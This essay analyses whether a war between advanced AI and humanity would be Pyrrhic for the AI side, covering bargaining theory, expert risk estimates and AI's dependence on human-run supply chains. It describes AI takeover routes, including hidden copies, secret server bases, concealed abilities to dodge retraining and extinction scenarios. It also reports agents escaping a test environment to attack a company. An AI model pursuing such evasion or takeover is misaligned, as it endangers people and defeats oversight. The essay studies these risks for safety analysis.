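# Would a war between advanced AI and humanity end in a Pyrrhic victory?

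## What a Pyrrhic victory would mean in a war between AI and humanity

A Pyrrhic victory is a win in which the winner loses so much that it amounts to a defeat. The phrase comes from Pyrrhus, a Greek king of Epirus who beat a Roman army at Asculum, in southern Italy, in 279 BC. Plutarch (*Life of Pyrrhus, 21*) cites an ancient historian who counted six thousand Roman dead and 3,505 on the winning side. Plutarch also reports that when someone congratulated Pyrrhus, he answered that one more such victory over the Romans would ruin him utterly.

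By the body count he had done well. His trouble was that he had lost much of the force he brought with him and nearly all his friends and generals, and he had nobody left at home to send for. Rome refilled its ranks quickly. So the ratio of losses matters less than whether the winner can replace what it lost and still needs. (The anecdote itself is shaky. Plutarch also reports a rival account with a single battle, no admitted Roman defeat and more than fifteen thousand dead.)

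A victory is Pyrrhic when the winner's losses leave it worse off than if it had not fought. The comparison is with what peace would have brought, which may differ from life before the war. A side that expected to lose everything in peace could win a ruined world and still be better off.

Many people who study the risks of advanced AI worry that future systems will be misaligned, meaning they will pursue goals their makers did not intend. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) why that could lead to violence. Humans and AI systems would compete for the same resources, and humans would want to switch off or retrain a misaligned system, which would prevent it from achieving any of its goals. A system has a goal in this sense if it acts to bring about some states of the world rather than others, so it does not have to be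 conscious or malicious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that asking whether AI will hate people does little to identify the mechanisms that could make it dangerous.

An AI that defeated humanity would not necessarily win, because both sides could lose. Most discussion of such a conflict asks only whether humans would lose. Jeffrey Heninger made this point in a 2023 essay for the research group AI Impacts, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). He was responding to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had said that losing to a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. If the AI still relied on human labour for its electricity and chips, killing all humans would destroy its own means of survival.

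### Four ways the war could end

From the AI side's point of view the possible endings fall into four groups, and each has a counterpart for humans.

| Outcome for the AI side | Example | Outcome for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap victory | The AI side takes control while power plants, chip factories and data centres keep running. | Defeat: loss of control over the future, possibly death |
| Pyrrhic victory | The AI side crushes all resistance but ends up with less working hardware than it could have used in peace. | Defeat, probably with heavier losses |
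| Mutual destruction | Every human dies, the electricity grid fails, and the machines stop. | Destruction |
| Defeat | Humans find every copy of the system and switch it off. | Victory, which may be cheap or Pyrrhic |

The last row matters because humans could also win a Pyrrhic victory. Salib and Goldstein cite an analysis in which Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, raises the possibility that stopping a rogue AI would require shutting down the global internet. Humans who did that might get rid of the AI but lose much of their economy.

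Whether a war counts as a Pyrrhic victory or mutual destruction depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose an AI kills everyone and then runs for a few years until its hardware wears out. In the first year it looks like the victor. But if its goals extend beyond those few years, it has lost what it needed to pursue them, and the war was a delayed form of mutual destruction. An AI whose only aim was a task it could finish in a month might consider the same events a victory with little loss.

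Heninger acknowledges this gap, saying that his argument covers only systems with long-term goals. He replies that a system without such goals would also have less reason to gather power and kill everyone. That seems right, but such a system could still have some reason to do so. He grants this when he notes that murder-suicide happens among humans and remains a problem worth considering.

### Takeover, extinction and victory

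People in this debate tend to treat AI systems taking control, humans dying out and the AI side winning as the same event, though they are different. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, shows how easily this happens. The most common version of the pessimistic case it maps, with fourteen chains of reasoning from twelve speakers, starts from a misaligned superintelligence that seeks resources and its own preservation. According to this argument, most possible goals leave no place for humans, so the system competes with humanity, overrides it or displaces it, "causing extinction or catastrophic harm". The argument does not address what condition the AI would be in afterward.

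Some writers distinguish an AI takeover from its consequences. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) lists several things that could make a takeover a catastrophe: humanity loses control over its future, all humans lose the standing they need to lead flourishing lives, or humans go extinct. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) draws a tree of outcomes and assigns separate probabilities to takeover and misalignment, so AI control leads to extinction, or at least permanent disempowerment, only on some branches.

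*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over well before humans go extinct. A pair of AI systems announce themselves as the new government, a sizeable minority of humans sides with them, and their faction wins a world war that kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasant, closely managed lives until the systems, having privately built a robot fleet that can run an economy without humans, exterminate them. The war is appalling for humans, but the AI side loses fairly little because it doesn't kill the people who keep its machines running until the machines no longer need them. The scenario isn't evidence that events would go this way, but it shows that AI could drive humanity extinct without its victory being Pyrrhic.

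Heninger's essay describes the reverse case, extinction without victory. An AI could also win without killing anyone. Salib and Goldstein define an AI attack as any strategy by which the AI might stop humans from pursuing their goals, and a human attack as anything that stops the AI from pursuing its own, including shutdown, retraining or total control. By those definitions, the war is about who gets to act on their goals. Whether victory would be Pyrrhic for the AI depends heavily on how it wins, and strategies that leave people alive and working destroy less of what it may need.

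Salib and Goldstein assume that either side, if it attacks, will attack with everything, because a limited attack would leave the opponent free to regroup. An AI that killed only the chief executive who meant to shut it down would face reprisals from a much wider coalition of humans, and humans who disabled an AI only temporarily should expect it to retaliate. The winner of an all-out fight gains control of whatever survives. They concede in a footnote that one could challenge this picture by doubting that either side could credibly threaten a devastating counterattack. If neither could, limited attacks would be less dangerous to the attacker, and the conflict would be less likely to take the form of all-out war.

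### Who would be fighting

"The AI side" could be one system or many. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, allows for a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents acting together, or a union, corporation or government of AI systems that differ from one another. He treats each of these as one player because he thinks the structure of the contest matters more than the structure of the contestants. Salib and Goldstein also treat the AI side as one player, and suggest that this simplification may leave out little that matters. They find it plausible that if millions of copies of a system share the same goals and can coordinate, their behaviour is best described as that of one decision-maker, but they leave open how to count AI systems.

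Whether victory would ruin the AI side depends partly on whether that side is a swarm of copies or a coalition of different systems. A swarm with one shared goal could lose most of its members and, as far as that goal is concerned, lose only computing capacity. A coalition might win a war that most of its members did not survive, and a member that foresaw this would have a reason to stay out. Humans would not be a single side either. In the takeover scenario above, they fight on both sides, and Goldstein thinks a conflict could take the form of civil war inside existing states, with AI systems too loosely organised to count as an army but able to disrupt a government.

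The strength of the AI side matters more than the number of systems in it. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels of power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, however badly the interests of the two conflict. Salib and Goldstein put the systems of their own day in this group, giving the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that its operators could switch off at once. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to, and might need nothing from humans and run no risk in attacking. Moderately powerful systems have roughly human-level abilities, with wide margins in both directions, so they have some chance of escaping or ending human control, but an all-out fight could also go badly for them.

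A Pyrrhic victory is a real concern for an AI deciding whether to fight only at this middle level of power. A weaker AI does not get as far as a war. Goldstein compares a conflict with a far more powerful AI to people stepping on ant-hills. The stronger side loses less as the gap in power grows, and in the extreme case theories about wars that harm both sides no longer apply.

The comparison with ants holds for the damage the loser inflicts, which does shrink toward zero, since ants cannot hurt the person who steps on them. But people do not depend on ants to keep their electricity on, as an AI might depend on humans, and a victor can suffer from the loser's absence as well as from its resistance. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an economy in which humans produce a good, called zinc, that an AI can steal. Even an AI so dominant that humans can neither punish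 it nor flee does badly by taking everything, because people who have lost everything have no incentive to produce more. Such an AI would probably still value what humans make, because it could leave them the tasks they do comparatively well and keep its own resources for work only it can do. Salib and Goldstein draw a similar conclusion and warn that even a superintelligent system does not automatically belong in the high-power group. The argument is theoretical, and it fails if an AI can replace human labour using fewer resources than it takes to keep humans alive. It does suggest that an AI's strength is not enough to show that it would lose little by winning.

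### The chance of winning, the share destroyed, and deterrence

The argument about whether such a war could be worth fighting depends largely on two quantities. The chance of winning, p, is the probability that the AI side defeats the human side if they fight. The share destroyed, d, is the fraction of the contested resources that the war destroys. Both come from the bargaining model of war, a standard account in political science of why opponents fight or settle, which Goldstein applies to AI. In his example, a side with an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the resources can expect to end up with two-fifths of the original total, so it prefers war only if it currently has less than that.

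An AI could therefore be almost certain to win and still end up with very little, if p and d were both close to one. The share destroyed is also a crude measure of ruin, because it treats every part of the total as equally valuable. Pyrrhus lost experienced commanders, and nothing else he had won could make up for them. Similarly, if an AI kept nine-tenths of the world's wealth but lost the few factories able to make its chips, d would be low even though the loss would be serious.

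Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it gained. It requires a credible threat and an opponent with something to lose. The second condition may not hold with AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little to fear from further punishment.

Mutually assured destruction, or MAD, is the extreme form of deterrence that people associate with nuclear weapons. Each side can still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack, and both know it. According to the NonZero Newsletter, a would-be attacker holds back because it knows the destruction would probably be mutual. If an AI would ruin itself by destroying humanity, that danger would deter it only if it knew about it.

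## How an AI side's chance of winning is estimated, and why the estimates are unreliable

AI and humanity have never fought a war, so nobody can calculate p, the AI side's chance of winning if there is a fight, from past results. People estimate it indirectly instead. Some argue from what AI could do in general, and others work through particular ways it might attack. Surveys collect expert opinions, and laboratories test existing systems. These methods all provide evidence about something close to p, but none of them measures p itself.

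### Arguing from what AI could do

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could defeat all of humanity combined, meaning that it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He set aside why AI would attack and asked readers to suppose that people, for some odd reason, kept building systems that coordinated to overthrow humanity.

An older argument held that a superintelligent AI, far cleverer than any human, might break into computers everywhere, manipulate whoever it needed and invent weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky found this plausible but thought the danger did not depend on superintelligence. His own argument assumes an AI that can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do.

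Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so whoever trained the first one would already have enough computing power to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky used an existing forecast of computing costs to calculate that, if the system arrived around 2036, its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, reserves included, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it, which might increase their number to billions.

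Karnofsky accepts that the AI side would have a harder time because humans could switch off its servers. If its plan became obvious while most of the servers were in a few places, humans could attack those places and drastically reduce its numbers. It would therefore need a base that humans could not easily shut down. It might pay people to rent property and servers in their own names, or trick them into doing so. It might also secretly use a company's servers while making them appear to do the company's work. From this base it could buy factories, develop weapons and break into the computers that control other people's weapons. Until it was ready, most of its members would behave well, much as most people who want a revolution avoid launching hopeless attacks alone.

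Karnofsky also considers whether AI systems used by many companies and governments would keep one another in check. He thinks they would not if the systems collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them, because the outcome would then depend on each side's total numbers and resources.

The argument gives good reason to think that p is above zero for a large and coordinated population of AI systems, but it doesn't establish how far above. Comparing numbers is a crude way to compare strength, since software needs machines to do physical tasks that soldiers can do themselves, such as holding a bridge. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the copies act together. If even a small fraction of them reported the plan, humans might find the hidden servers early. It is also crucial whether the AI side secures its base before humans notice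 and act. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would respond in time, because civil wars and revolutions can break out quickly. He may be right, but p could be low or high depending on this judgement about timing.

### Working through particular attacks

Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who raised the possibility of shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI, led a study that asked a narrower question. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to describe how AI could kill every human being. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one that would prove them wrong. Vermeer gives an account of the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

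The team examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. Nuclear weapons seemed unable to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Vermeer expects such an attack would be cataclysmic, but some people would survive.

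The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), could not determine whether this was a likely threat and could not rule it out.

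The climate scenario came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can produce greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and some of them last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

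According to the study, an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans:

- the aim of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

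The team judged each kind of attack mostly on its own, but the report recognises that a real adversary might combine them. For example, a pathogen would not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if the AI also fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered.

A more serious problem in estimating p is that killing everyone is different from winning. *Yes, RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors seldom kill the whole population of the territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in eight thousand of the country's inhabitants. The reply adds that once an AI had control, it could kill people at whatever pace it liked.

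The reply is right that victory can take far fewer deaths than extinction, but I don't think the ratio between the two death tolls should carry much weight in estimates of the AI side's chance of winning.

The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it, and their government carried on the war from London.

RAND's findings therefore don't set a lower or upper bound on p, since an AI could win without killing everyone, or fail to win even if it did. The first of the four requirements is also irrelevant to p, because p applies only once the two sides are fighting.

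### Asking experts

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about extinction since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the results. Respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. About a quarter of respondents answered 25 percent or more.

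AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The wording of questions can also change the answers a great deal. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. People whose answers to such similar questions are 56 years apart may not have a settled view for a survey to measure.

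The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) avoids some of this vagueness. Its panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median estimate was 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10 percent if progress is rapid enough that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything reached that scale.

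Other studies estimate the chance of much less severe outcomes. In an MIT study, 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or large-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Any of these could happen without anyone losing a war.

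Audiences with a particular interest in the subject give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median estimate of 70 percent for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded.

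In September 2026 several people who build AI publicly gave their views on its dangers. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed, and TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but saw many ways for AI to go badly. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, though people could survive such a loss.

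| Whose estimate | Event | Period or condition | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | Future AI advances | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, median | AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100, after slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% | TheWrap |
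| Harvard audience, median | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Unimpeded AI development | 70% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

It is unclear how much statements by laboratory staff should count, since they know the systems well but have interests of their own. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected some of the messaging could be marketing, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The people who speak up are also an unusual group. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda, who put it at 10 percent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*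 notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that the sample isn't representative.

Experts have no data from which to calculate these probabilities, a deeper problem that better sampling would not fix. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has himself given an estimate of 10 to 20 percent, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* he says that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

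### Why a probability of extinction is not p

Even a perfectly accurate probability of extinction would not reveal p. For AI to wipe out humanity by winning a war, three things have to happen. There has to be a war, the AI side has to win it, and everyone has to die as a result. So

chance of extinction through an AI victory = chance of war × p × chance that everyone dies if the AI side wins.

Two people can give the same survey answer about the risk of extinction and still disagree widely about who would win a war. Suppose both put the chance of human extinction through a war with AI at 10 percent. If one thinks war has an 80 percent chance of happening and that an AI victory would kill everyone nine times out of ten, that person must give the AI side about a 14 percent chance of winning. If the other thinks war has a 50 percent chance of happening and that only a quarter of AI victories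 would end in extinction, that person must give the AI side an 80 percent chance of winning.

The last term is disputed. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people, but it describes literal extinction as unlikely and the subject as very speculative. Published figures also include deaths outside any war between AI and humans, such as those from a pathogen that terrorists design with AI's help.

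Hubinger says the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence instead. A superintelligent system could belong to the high-power group, so his estimate is weak evidence about p for a moderately powerful AI.

### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to list what the AI side would have to do to win, give each step a probability, and multiply. Suppose it has to copy itself beyond human reach, gather money and hardware in secret, acquire robots or human helpers, disable the forces that could hurt it, and keep its machines running throughout. A forecaster who gives each step a 50 percent chance gets about 3 percent for all five. At 70 percent per step the result is 17 percent, and at 90 percent it is 59 percent. None of these inputs looks unreasonable, and there is little evidence for choosing between them.

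Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded. An AI that has already hidden millions of copies from every government is probably very capable, so it should be given a higher chance of managing the remaining steps. In the extreme case, all five steps might depend entirely on one unknown, such as whether the AI is much better than humans at deception. If that had a probability of 0.5, the chance of completing all five steps would be 50 percent, rather than the 3 percent obtained by multiplying 0.5 by itself five times.

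A forecaster can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to one. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. A reader commenting on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought such writing tended to understate the risk, and suggested the fallacy as one reason their overall estimate differed from the report's.

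Finally, a list of steps describes only one route to victory. If the AI side had three independent routes, its total chance of winning would be about 9 percent if each had a 3 percent chance, and 93 percent if each had a 59 percent chance. Breaking the problem into steps helps people see where they disagree, but it doesn't make up for what they don't know about each step.

### Testing existing systems

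Tests at least measure what models have actually done. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has models attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A successful attack shows that a model can break into similar networks. Estimating p from that result would also require knowing how many important systems resemble the range, how quickly people would disconnect them, and whether a break-in would give the AI side anything it could keep.

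Scoring can make measurements of an AI's abilities unreliable, even before anyone uses them to estimate its chance of winning. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. One might argue that cheating deserves credit in a test of fighting ability, since an opponent in a war would not follow the test's rules.

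Turning a score into a chance of winning requires a record of past contests. In chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to take about 76 percent of the points, counting a draw as half, because ratings are calculated from the results of many games between rated players. No such record exists for wars between AI and humans, so results from cyber ranges or time horizons can't be converted in the same way. Goldstein similarly argues that there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test into a percentage chance of victory.

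Real incidents can provide evidence that tests don't. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test worked and get around it. This gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that many AI systems could coordinate without permission. But the agents were attacking one company to do well in a test, which is very different from defeating people who know they are at war.

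### Why p would stay hard to know

Better tests would help only partly, because several of the difficulties come from the nature of the conflict. One that Goldstein identifies is the lack of a track record. Human enemies have often fought before, sometimes over the same territory, and each can study how the other performed. They usually know something about each other's spending on weapons, and the weapons have often been used before. But a war with AI might be largely about access to information or control of the internet, and there have been few such conflicts.

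The two sides would also be physically very different. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI, and an attack on computer hardware would not directly injure a person. Experience with human armies is therefore a poor guide to what would stop the AI side or what it could do in return.

An AI's actions would also be hard to predict. Its plans emerge from training rather than being written by developers, and people have limited insight into how it will pursue its goals. A system that behaves predictably in tests may use surprising methods in a new environment, such as a first war. Goldstein adds that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds. That speed would matter a great deal if the fighting were mostly hacking, but much less if the AI side had to wait for a factory to build its robots.

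One way to estimate the chance without a record of past cases is to look at events that seem similar. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected sets of events that might be representative of an AI takeover or of extinction, and used them to produce starting probabilities. He calls the exercise rough and says it required a number of subjective judgement calls. The estimate depends most on which events are chosen for comparison. A war between AI and humans might resemble a colonial conquest, a civil war or the arrival of a new species, and there is no agreed way to decide which.

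### Why the two sides would disagree

Goldstein gives reasons to doubt that AI systems and humans would settle on the same estimate of p, the AI side's chance of winning, even if p were equally uncertain for both. They may analyse data in different ways and reach different conclusions from the same facts. If both sides are too confident of winning, they may find no deal that each prefers to fighting.

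Goldstein expects humans in particular to be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be full agents, and may keep thinking of them as obedient tools. A leader who thinks that way will put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

The expert surveys only partly fit Goldstein's description. Respondents who assign a 10 percent chance to extinction or permanent loss of power are not assuming that humans would always win. The general public may fit it better. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars in damage before the end of 2050. The median member of the public said 35 percent, compared with 62 percent among experts. In a crisis, the opinions of the few people who decide whether to fight would matter most, and no survey of AI researchers measures those.

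An AI might judge its own strength better than humans can. Goldstein notes that current language models already show a good deal of awareness of their own situation, including what they can do. But while an AI can check a prediction about programming by attempting the program, it has no comparable way to check a prediction about winning a war. Consulting many copies of itself would not help much, since they would tend to make the same error and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

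Both sides would also have reasons to mislead each other. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide a weapon so that the enemy can't prepare for it. An AI has a further reason to conceal its abilities, because humans may retrain it or switch it off if it looks dangerous. The tests people use to estimate p would then measure what the AI chose to show. Goldstein thinks bluffing could have a larger effect than usual here, because AI abilities are already so uncertain.

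Humans have misjudged their chances even against other humans. Goldstein cites the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba and lost within three days. He also suggests, more tentatively, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq illustrates a different error, since American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks but then spent years fighting an insurgency. Someone could have confidently and correctly predicted that the Iraqi government would fall and still have badly misjudged the losses that followed.

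A couple of cases can't show how accurate war forecasts usually are. The sample is also biased, because opponents who judge the odds correctly are more likely to settle without a war. Still, the cases suggest that an attacker that misjudges p may also misjudge d, the share destroyed. If it underestimates its opponent, it is less likely to win than it thinks, and will probably suffer more damage than it expects if it does win.

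### What can still be said

Conditional estimates are easier to defend than a single figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely after rapid AI progress as after slow progress. They could be wrong about both probabilities and still be right that faster progress raises the risk. Estimates of p could be conditional too. Knowing how the odds change if the AI side controls robot factories, or if humans detect its plan early, would be more useful than having one number that averages over all such cases.

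It is sometimes easier to tell whether p is rising or falling than to estimate its value. Other things being equal, p should rise as AI systems run in larger numbers, operate more weapons and machines, and get better at avoiding shutdown. It should fall if humans get better at finding and isolating hidden copies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI agents might be able to take over parts of the internet within six months to a year, according to Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* (2026). If he is right, p is rising, though he did not claim to know its value. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, propose tracking risk through three indicators derived from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators might warn of a change without anyone having to predict the result of a war.

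A rough range can also be enough for a decision. In the bargaining model, an AI side that expects a share q of the resources in peace gains from war only if p × (1 − d) is greater than q, where p is its chance of winning and d is the share of resources the war would destroy. Suppose it expects 30 percent in peace and the war would destroy half of everything. It would need a greater than 60 percent chance of winning, so any estimate between 10 and 50 percent favors peace. If the war would destroy four-fifths, even certain victory would leave the AI side with only 20 percent, so peace would be better whatever its chance of winning.

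## What an AI would lose by destroying human society

The fighting would cause some of the destruction in a war between AI and humanity. But the AI side could also lose most of what it needs even if none of its machines were hit, because the people who keep them running would be dead. For an AI that still depends on human labour, those deaths alone could push d, the share destroyed, close to one.

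### What people still do to keep AI running

An AI model is software, so it can act only while it has working chips and the electricity to run them. Both come from long supply chains with people working at every stage. The table estimates how soon each stage would fail if everyone died and no machine took over their work. Nobody has tested these estimates, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

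| Link | What people still do | How soon the AI would feel their absence |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations, deliver fuel, balance the grid, mend lines | Days to weeks |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and chillers | Minutes after a breakdown |
| Spare parts and repairs | Find faults, reset servers, swap components | Days for the first failures, years for the whole stock |
| Chips | Run and adjust the machines in chip factories | Years, as existing chips wear out |
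| Chip-making tools | Build, install and service them | As soon as the AI needs new chips |
| Mining | Dig and purify quartz and metals | Months or years, as stockpiles run out |
| Transport | Load, unload and repair vehicles, reach remote sites | Days for fuel, longer for other supplies |

Electricity is the most urgent problem. Power stations need fuel and operators, and someone has to match supply to demand and restore lines after a fault. Informal guesses about how long an unattended grid would last range from a few days to a couple of weeks. Data centres have backup generators, but somebody has to deliver their fuel. When the power fails, the cooling fails too, and overheated chips shut down.

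Even if the power stayed on, servers would keep failing. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. About 78 percent had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a run on 32,000 GPUs. Thirty-seven of the interruptions in that run involved numerical errors or silently corrupted data. They came from only seven machines, but finding the causes took hours to days.

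An AI could do some of this work itself. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. About 46 percent concerned software, which an AI could presumably fix without physical access. Another 41 percent concerned hardware, and 13 percent concerned the building or its environment. The paper also presents a program that predicts GPU failures. It typically gives 17 to 36 hours' warning of the failures it catches, depending on the fault, but this helps only if someone can then inspect or replace the chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-scale example of neglect, in which a memory error on an Illinois supercomputer lasted 17 days because no monitoring was in place to prompt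 a reset.

Figures on automation can make data centres look more independent than they are. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system managing roughly 2,000 AI chips, in which the share of hardware failures where the training job recovered without human intervention rose from 43 percent in March 2025 to 98 percent in July. The broken machines still had to wait for an outside company to service them, and some of the paper's calculations assume that replacements are available immediately. Without that company, the cluster would shrink a little with every fault, even if the training job recovered.

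Making new chips would be much harder than maintaining old ones. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, debate the problem in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. The work is also spread around the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do whatever the machines can't. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, though she says she doesn't know the number and would like someone to work it out.

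### Heninger's argument and the objections to it

In an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger argues that an AI would doom itself by killing all humans, partly because its chips would be hard to replace. He estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, after which the AI would need a replacement from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can carry out each step. Much of their knowledge has never been written down, because engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

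Heninger accepts that a sufficiently clever AI might work all this out for itself, but it couldn't be confident of that without trying, so it would be staking its future on untested skills. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, because running a chip factory also takes skills that most people, despite having capable hands, don't have.

The AI could therefore practise first and attack later. Heninger replies that people would notice, since it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors than whether it is lying about its goals. But the AI may not have to practise in secret. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, expects AI companies, chip factories and toolmakers to race to automate their own work once AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. An AI could then learn what it needed with its owners' encouragement, without revealing anything about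 its intentions. Lee is less sure that chip factories have so much to gain, because he expects that they have already automated most routine tasks, leaving people with the expertise that is hardest to pass on.

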